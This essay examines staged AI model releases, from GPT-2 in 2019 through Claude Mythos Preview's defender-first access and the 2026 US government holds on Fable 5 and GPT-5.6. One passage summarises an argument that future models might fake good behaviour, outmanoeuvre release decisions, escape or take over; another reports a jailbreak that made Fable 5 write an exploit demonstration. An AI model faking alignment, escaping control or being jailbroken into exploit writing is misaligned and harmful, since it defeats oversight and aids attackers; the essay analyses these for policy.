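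Amodei gives another reason to expect imitation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and a delay of several weeks would set a competitor back far more than most practices it might copy. Anthropic did postpone its model after OpenAI's two stops, but it attributed the decision to its own higher standards, so the order of events is weak evidence that it was imitating OpenAI.

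Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that OpenAI and rival companies would take together, though agreement looked difficult. In the middle range of the example, a developer pauses only if it knows its rival has paused too. In November, OpenAI complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards.

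## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model one size at a time

A developer can also release a finished system in steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a family of four language models trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, co-written by Dario Amodei, announced the family on 14 February. OpenAI published the smallest model and withheld the other three. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

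Over the next nine months OpenAI published the larger models one at a time:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the largest | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI feared that people would use the largest model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other private information). It called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It announced no plan for releasing the rest. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI revised its position in May and began to call its approach staged release. The time between releases would let people study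 the models' properties, discuss their effects on society and see how others used them.

OpenAI could not take back a model once it was published, so it kept only the option to stop before the next size. Each published model served as a test of the next one, but the test could provide stronger evidence of danger than of safety. If someone had run a disinformation campaign with the 355-million-parameter model, they could probably have run a better one with a larger model, but if nobody did, the model might have been too weak to be worth misusing.

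### What OpenAI learned between steps

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) sets out most of the evidence. The credibility scores in the table come from a Cornell University survey with about 200 readers for each model. Text from the largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than text from the next largest. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that this small increase made it "more inclined to release" the largest model.

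The increase could easily be due to chance. If readers' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 would be

2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2

The last increase is about that size, and the earlier one, 0.65, is more than three times as large. The survey therefore gives some support to OpenAI's view that the final step added little. But a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a series of small steps that it would have refused as a single jump. Credibility rose by 0.84 between the May and November models, and nobody measured the rise from the February model.

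The detection results were less reassuring. Solaiman and colleagues found that a simple detector could tell machine text from human text 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest (guessing would give 50%). A stronger detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text. OpenAI had said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, that a usable detection system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

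The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy matters because most text is genuine. Suppose that 10,000 out of a million articles are machine-written and that a detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 95% accuracy, it flags 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of the articles it flags are genuine. At 99.9%, only about one in eleven flagged articles is genuine.

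OpenAI also looked for misuse. On public forums it found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody doing it. They generally showed little technical knowledge, and the talk had declined by May. In November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse, though a search like this can miss capable groups that don't discuss their plans in public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was at least possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism.

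### Whether any result could have stopped a release

In August OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan to publish the largest model. A well-documented disinformation campaign would probably have stopped or at least delayed that release.

The other results seem to have had less influence. The August post reported that 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. Detection never reached the accuracy OpenAI thought necessary, but the company still published the largest model, partly to help researchers build better detectors.

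In May, OpenAI had listed factors in its decision, such as how easily people could use each model and how soon others might copy it. It did not say how much each factor counted or what result would make it stop. OpenAI therefore barely met Adner and Levinthal's first condition, that a firm sets out its reasons for stopping in advance.

OpenAI did not speed up its schedule either when other developers released larger language models between August and November, which weakened the case for waiting. It kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete example of staged release. By then the remaining wait had little option value, because OpenAI was no longer waiting for information that might change its decision. The example may still have been useful to other developers, and the wait gave researchers more time to work on detection.

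### A choice that was running out

OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some developers of similar systems, including Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, also withheld their largest versions.

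This kind of cooperation fails as soon as one group publishes. Suppose that five groups each have a 5% chance per month of releasing their copy. The chance that none of them does so in nine months is

0.95^(5 × 9) ≈ 0.10

Between OpenAI's August release and its last one, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They wrote that two master's students with no experience in language modelling could replicate many of OpenAI's results. The work was fairly easy because they could adapt the code of Grover, the language model built by the Allen Institute and University of Washington team. They also argued that publishing the model would help defenders, since large language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written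 text.

OpenGPT-2 had similar perplexity to the original on most test collections. That does not guarantee equally convincing text, and copies can turn out worse than expected. Connor Leahy, another independent developer, reported in his *Addendum* that his 1.5-billion-parameter copy performed significantly worse than OpenAI's model, despite being identical in most technical details. Withholding a model can therefore retain some value after others have tried to rebuild it, but OpenAI had much less to protect once OpenGPT-2 was available to anyone.

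Copying a model also gets cheaper over time. Willison (2026) quotes figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. On average, the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, so it halved about every nine months, which is how long OpenAI's whole staged release took. Even if no group had published a copy in 2019, more and more people would have been able to afford to make one.

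### The objections in 2019

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Axios reported that some accused it of a media stunt and of unnecessarily holding back an important advance. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) also recorded the opposite complaint, that the model was nothing special. The two objections weaken each other, because researchers lost little by not having the model if it was nothing special.

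The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to hints of danger without evidence. The publicity may even have drawn interest in misuse, since Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum talk about it to media attention after the February announcement.

The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), a repost of an article from The Verge, reports criticism from Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and research director at Nvidia, who said that withholding models put academics at a big disadvantage because few of them could afford to train their own. In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that OpenAI was not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad, and that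 it was considering access for vetted partners.

OpenAI shared the two largest models with partners from May, and by August four research institutions were studying them. Lawfare credited this arrangement with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives to large institutions, but it helped only those OpenAI selected. The Brown team tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's authors about details of the model and its evaluation.

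The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The lack of observed misuse suggests that the critics were closer to right about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI did not have that evidence in February, and waiting nine months provided some of it with fairly little downside. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which was working with OpenAI on publication rules, called the process a useful experiment.

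### LLaMA and the limits of trusted recipients

In February 2023 Meta tried to restrict a release by user instead of by model size. It offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. The restricted stage was too short to matter, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists the first Llama among the "open releases" that alarmed American legislators.

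OpenAI had also given unpublished weights to outsiders, but only to a few partners. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance that they stay private is 96% with four recipients and 37% with 100. A developer that shares its weights with more partners to learn more about its model is therefore more likely to lose control of them. With a hosted service, it can add users without sending anyone the files.

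### From model sizes to hosted access

OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through a hosted service in 2020, and most leading developers in the United States now release their best models this way. As a result, "staged release", which for GPT-2 meant publishing weaker models before the strongest, now usually means giving a finished model to a small group first, or withholding features such as fine-tuning, and widening access as the developer finds and fixes problems. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

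These newer stages can be reversed, unlike GPT-2's, but they are much vaguer. Anyone could check which size of GPT-2 OpenAI had published, whereas a company can call almost any gradual launch staged, even if it plans no review before the next step.

Some of the limits are hard to enforce. A model can do more with scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and customers with API access can write their own. To prevent this, a developer can offer the model only through its own app at first. It can also limit how many requests each customer sends, or keep its best scaffolding private.

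People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a model that is only slightly better than its predecessors needs a staged release. A small gain should bring little new danger. If the developer has tested the model thoroughly, left a margin for error and set up good monitoring, it may learn almost nothing new from a narrow launch. But few developers are likely to do all of this well, and a wider group of testers can find weaknesses that the company missed. Early stages are also more useful if the developer plans to publish the weights.

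The case for skipping stages depends on the gain being small. Small gains add up, as GPT-2's credibility scores did, so a developer should compare a new model with the last one that went through a full staged release, even if that model is several versions old. The developer also needs to know beforehand how large the gain will be, which Pachocki's account suggests is not always possible.

Hosted access does not stop others from catching up, either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A hosted stage as long as GPT-2's nine months could therefore outlast the developer's lead on some tasks. Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly, so it may be smaller now. Moonshot's claim for its open-weight Kimi K3 suggests that the lag may be gone on some tasks,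 but the claim rests on the company's own result.

Some developers now publish weights only for models that are less capable than the best hosted ones. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release of its open-weight model GPT-OSS in August 2025 partly because it was behind the best hosted models, and launched the more capable GPT-5 two days later. Hosting the stronger models first lets a developer see how people use an ability on its own servers before it gives up control of a model with similar abilities. AI Frontiers objects that this practice leaves everyone else dependent on a few companies for the most capable models. Anandkumar made a similar complaint on behalf of academics in 2019.

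## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: early access for defenders

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in stages in 2026, was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker break into software, and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI, by contrast, had used the months between its GPT-2 releases mainly to look for signs of harm. Unlike the first stage in the earlier investment example, which is valuable for the information it provides, early access for defenders is valuable if it makes the next stage less dangerous, even if the developer learns nothing new.

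According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Independent tests do put it ahead at exploiting them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, so these scores don't fully answer the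 objection.

### From Anthropic's staff to the public

Anthropic widened access in several steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing's launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public, to a related model with some abilities blocked |

Before deploying Claude Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. This was its first such review before an internal deployment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Many of the partners then used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced the programme in April.

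The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model only to secure their own software and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

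The members of the June group came from more than 15 countries and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

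Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, but the company chose to make general release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it said that it did not yet have robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released a model of the same class to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

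Anthropic released the new model in two forms, which probably explains the apparent contradiction. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant blocks and went only to trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. Blocking most work in a field is easier than telling a defender's request from an attacker's. But Anthropic had not published a standard for "robust enough", so outsiders could not check whether it had met its own condition.

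The public gained access 105 days after Anthropic's staff did and 63 days after the April announcement. The US government soon interrupted this last stage by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both new models.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed, so the number of flaws fixed is a better measure of what early access achieved than the number found.

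By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Only Mozilla's figure is a count of repairs, and Anthropic published no total for all the partners, partly because companies usually keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install the fix.

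There is more information about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The model first produces a list of possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the software and are often volunteers. Some maintainers prefer to receive the findings without this review. Anthropic (2026) tracks the results on a public dashboard, and Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security discussions, preserves some of its figures from May:

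| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and the maintainers released about three patches a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

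Patching has been slow mainly because too few people are available to check the reports and write the patches, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. False alarms are not the main cause, since the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. In May, Anthropic said a serious bug took two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest cases.

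The dashboard may undercount repairs, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it counts a patch as soon as maintainers release it, whether or not anyone has installed it. Five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck gave a much lower figure, finding that maintainers had fixed 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Most of those findings had never reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,300 that VulnCheck counted as reported or fixed, maintainers had repaired about 9%.

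Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers can. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for business customers. They used it with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but the comparison suggests that having staff who can change the code matters at least as much as having the strongest model.

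### Independent evidence from public records

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used public records of vulnerabilities to compare 13 companies and organisations in Glasswing with 267 Chinese companies. None of the Chinese companies could join, because Anthropic bars companies controlled from China from using any of its models. Vulnerability disclosures by the Glasswing members more than doubled relative to the Chinese group, an increase of about 36 per member each month. The members also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and took no longer than before to fix the ones reported to them. Early access therefore seems to have produced more repairs at large companies that maintain their own software.

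Its effect on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing members' disclosed flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk finds that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. But in a comparison with large companies outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change. More disclosures can lower the share without preventing any attacks. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws, the share is 1.4% when a company discloses 1,000 flaws and about 0.6% when it discloses 2,500.

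Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, who could have learned from the published flaws where to look. The results are weaker evidence that attackers did less damage. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches, and Anthropic had chosen the partners, which may have differed from other companies in ways the comparison did not account for.

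### A bank, an attacker and a window for repair

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models the choice between withholding such a model, staging its release and releasing it at once. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs each one it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one to cause a breach. Early access gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack begins.

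A simple example, separate from Gans's own equations, shows why the best window can be long, short or zero. Suppose the software has 20 flaws, and in each week of the window the bank has a 10% chance of finding and repairing each one that remains. Once the model is public, the attacker has a 2% chance of finding and using each flaw that is left. After a window of w weeks, the chance of a breach is

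1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.9^w)^20

A breach costs $100 million. Each week of delay also costs the people waiting for the model something, here either $1 million or $3 million. The last two columns add this cost to the expected cost of a breach:

| Window | Chance of a breach | Total cost if a week costs $1 million | Total cost if a week costs $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | $33 million | $33 million |
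| 4 weeks | 23% | $27 million | $35 million |
| 12 weeks | 11% | $23 million | $47 million |
| 24 weeks | 3% | $27 million | $75 million |

If a week of delay costs $1 million, a window of about 12 weeks is best, unless immediate access for everyone would be worth less than about $23 million in total. In that case, the developer should withhold the model, because even the best window would leave a net loss. If a week of delay costs $3 million, the developer should release the model immediately.

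Gans adds liability, the share of the harm from a breach that the bank has to pay for. The window gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability affects how much incentive it has to use that time. Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even when the bank has a window. Higher liability leads the bank to spend more on defence, but an attacker who expects repairs will attack sooner. The extra spending can then exceed the reduction in expected harm. For example, if the bank spends another $5 million and the attacker's haste limits the reduction to $4 million, the higher liability results in a net loss of $1 million.

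A longer window calls for liability that is at least as high, because the bank's incentives can work while the attacker has no access. In the main case Gans studies, full liability is best once the window is long enough. However, a longer window also delays the benefits of wider access, and the greater those benefits are, the more they can justify a shorter window with only partial liability. Depending on the balance of harms and benefits, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once, with liability set to match.

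Gans also considers models that make both sides better at searching. These improvements widen the range of cases in which staged access is best, but they don't necessarily lengthen the best period of exclusive access, so a developer can't assume that each stronger model needs a longer period than the last.

These policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small enough, and it is unclear whether they extend to an operating system with thousands of unknown flaws. The bank also repairs whatever it finds, which is much more realistic for Mozilla than for volunteer maintainers. If there are too few people to write patches and the weekly chance of repair in the example falls from 10% to 1%, a 12-week window lowers the chance of a breach only from 33% to 30%. That reduction is worth about $3 million, but the window costs at least $12 million.

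Liability would help little here. Volunteers who give their software away have no revenue to pay damages from, and some would probably stop maintaining it if they were liable. Money and staff for repairs seem more useful, but Anthropic's $4 million in donations is small next to the $100 million of model use it promised.

### The gap between internal and public models

Gans counts the harm from attackers who gain access too early. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 essay on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, considers what happens inside the developer while everyone else waits for access. It recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

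The argument is about future models that could seize power, either for themselves or for a small group of people. A company would first use such a model internally for AI research, including to help build a more capable successor. If the first model had harmful goals, it could pass them on. By the time the company tested the successor for public release, the successor might be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release or escape. The company would therefore need to catch the problem before using the first model internally.

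The author also thinks delay itself does harm. If the best models stay inside a few companies, the public and governments have less time to understand them and respond. Power becomes more concentrated, and outsiders cannot use the models for safety research or to improve public debate and cooperation. The author thinks a limited programme such as Glasswing misses most of the benefits of wide release, because full public use reveals more about what a model can do and makes more people aware of it.

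The history of Mythos Preview supports part of this case. Anthropic reviewed the model for one day before giving it to its staff, but the public waited 105 days for a related model. The company discovered some problems in its safety processes only after staff had begun using Mythos Preview. In November, Anthropic directly addressed release to staff by adopting a 14-day wait before a new model can help with research on its successors.

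Delay leads to larger jumps later if a company skips a release, or holds back several models and then releases only the latest. If it finishes a model every three months and holds each one back for three months, the public still sees every step, only later. Anthropic did skip a release, since it never made Mythos Preview generally available. According to the author, if a large jump came, society might be less prepared than if public models had improved gradually.

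The author concedes that holding back the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. The effect over the next one to five years is less clear, and the author expects delay to do more harm than good in the long run, though not with certainty. A company might even do best against misuse by always keeping public models well behind those available to trusted defenders, but the author considers that strategy expensive and fragile. Biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but having models refuse dangerous biology requests also hinders defenders less.

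Public release also lets rivals use the model in their own AI research or train their models on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field. The author thinks this may be the largest drawback of release, but tentatively guesses that the benefits are still greater.

One reader replied that the essay's real implication is that companies should delay development and internal deployment. Another reader thought an AI takeover was much more likely to begin with a model in internal use than with a public one. Both replies strengthen the case for earlier checks, but neither shows that an immediate public release would have been better for Mythos Preview. The author believes it would have been, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic was using a much lower threshold. A wave of ordinary cyberattacks could do great damage without approaching a global catastrophe,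 and Mosk's results suggest that large companies used the delay to repair flaws.

### Organisations outside the first group

All the launch partners were headquartered in the United States. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly confirmed by late April. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup also had access, and that other banks around the world were trying to get it.

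Starting with the largest suppliers made sense because a fix to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including organisations without access to the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) agreed with this choice but noted that it does not cover software such as regional banking systems, medical devices and industrial controls. Without expert help, Mythos is probably least effective on such software, because its training included less of it. That gives organisations using this software some protection, but an attacker who knows their systems well could supply the missing expertise.

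Many of them also lack the staff to act on what a model finds. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, treated critical organisations with weak security as a separate group from the major defenders. Anthropic's June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations, bringing the total to about 200. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools.

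Independent researchers who earn a reward for each valid flaw they report in other companies' software did not get access either. Mosk found that those who had worked only on Glasswing members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Companies outside the programme therefore got some help from researchers Mythos had displaced, but they still had to fix the flaws these researchers found.

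An online forum post, *Proposal*, suggests making early access a standard step for new models. A fixed group of organisations would have two or three months to test each model, secure their software and publish their views on whether the model was safe. A critic replied that developers would judge who is trustworthy largely by connections to established institutions, so already powerful organisations would gain further advantages. The critic added that skilled attackers would put more effort into passing the checks than ordinary defenders would. The proposer answered that a few dozen organisations are easier to monitor than the whole public, and that the group could rotate. The critic doubted that rotation would help if every member came from the same small circle.

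The critic worried less about a temporary head start than about a permanent difference between what partners and the public can do. Later events have supported that concern. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members to one of them, Specialized Access. Smaller security teams can now apply, which answers some of the complaints about the first group. But the public versions still block some of the same work, and Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

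### How quickly rivals caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Its lead was already modest in one test of 898 real vulnerabilities, where Mosk reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. By early September, five months after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had suspected in August of reaching its "Critical" level of cyber ability.

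Chinese developers were further behind. Mosk cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that their best models trailed American models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Most of the 4,458 open-source flaws without a known patch in November could therefore still have been unpatched when selected defenders were no longer the only ones with such a model.

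Google later used a similar sequence for Gemini 4 Carbon. It first gave the model to selected security experts and planned to add trusted partners through its Fairwind programme, according to Hindustan Times. Fairwind's 650 partners include Accenture and CrowdStrike. Glasswing had fewer than a third as many partners in June. Google then released Carbon to subscribers on its most expensive plan and to paying API customers.

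Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't measure how many flaws the Fairwind partners repaired before the wider release. For the public version, Google relies on safeguards that include monitoring the model's reasoning and blocking misuse as it happens.

Once its introductory price ends, Carbon will cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than a sixth of what Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members for Mythos Preview. A regional bank or a small software company can afford to scan a lot of code at that price, but it still has to find people to fix the flaws.

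## GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5: releases held back by the US government

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their own when to widen access to GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, the US government intervened in such decisions twice within two weeks. Its first action led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch. It then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before launch.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
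|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models and Anthropic suspends them |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions |
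| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### A review process that did not exist yet

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had cyber abilities strong enough to need special handling. Developers could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with officials. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

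The partner stage follows the 30 days, and the order does not set its length. General release could therefore come much more than 30 days after the government first receives a model.

Developers had little time to prepare for this. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14 (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). In mid-May, a company preparing a summer launch could not have known which period it would face. Both interventions then came before the framework was due.

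### Fable 5: withdrawal after three days

The trouble began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. According to Fortune (2026), he said he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' models.

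The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick used export-control law, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often done this for sales of chips to China. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even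 someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the order unprecedented. The order's legal basis is also open to question because, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

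Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.

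Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. These judgements come from Anthropic and a reviewer it chose, but outsiders can easily repeat the comparison with other models. If the comparison holds, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from a foreign military.

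During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

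### GPT-5.6: a first stage at the government's request

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, but the government used no comparable legal power against the company. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

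OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). About 20 organisations took part at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

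A White House official later denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Even if that is legally correct, OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would be risky, because it received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two newest models.

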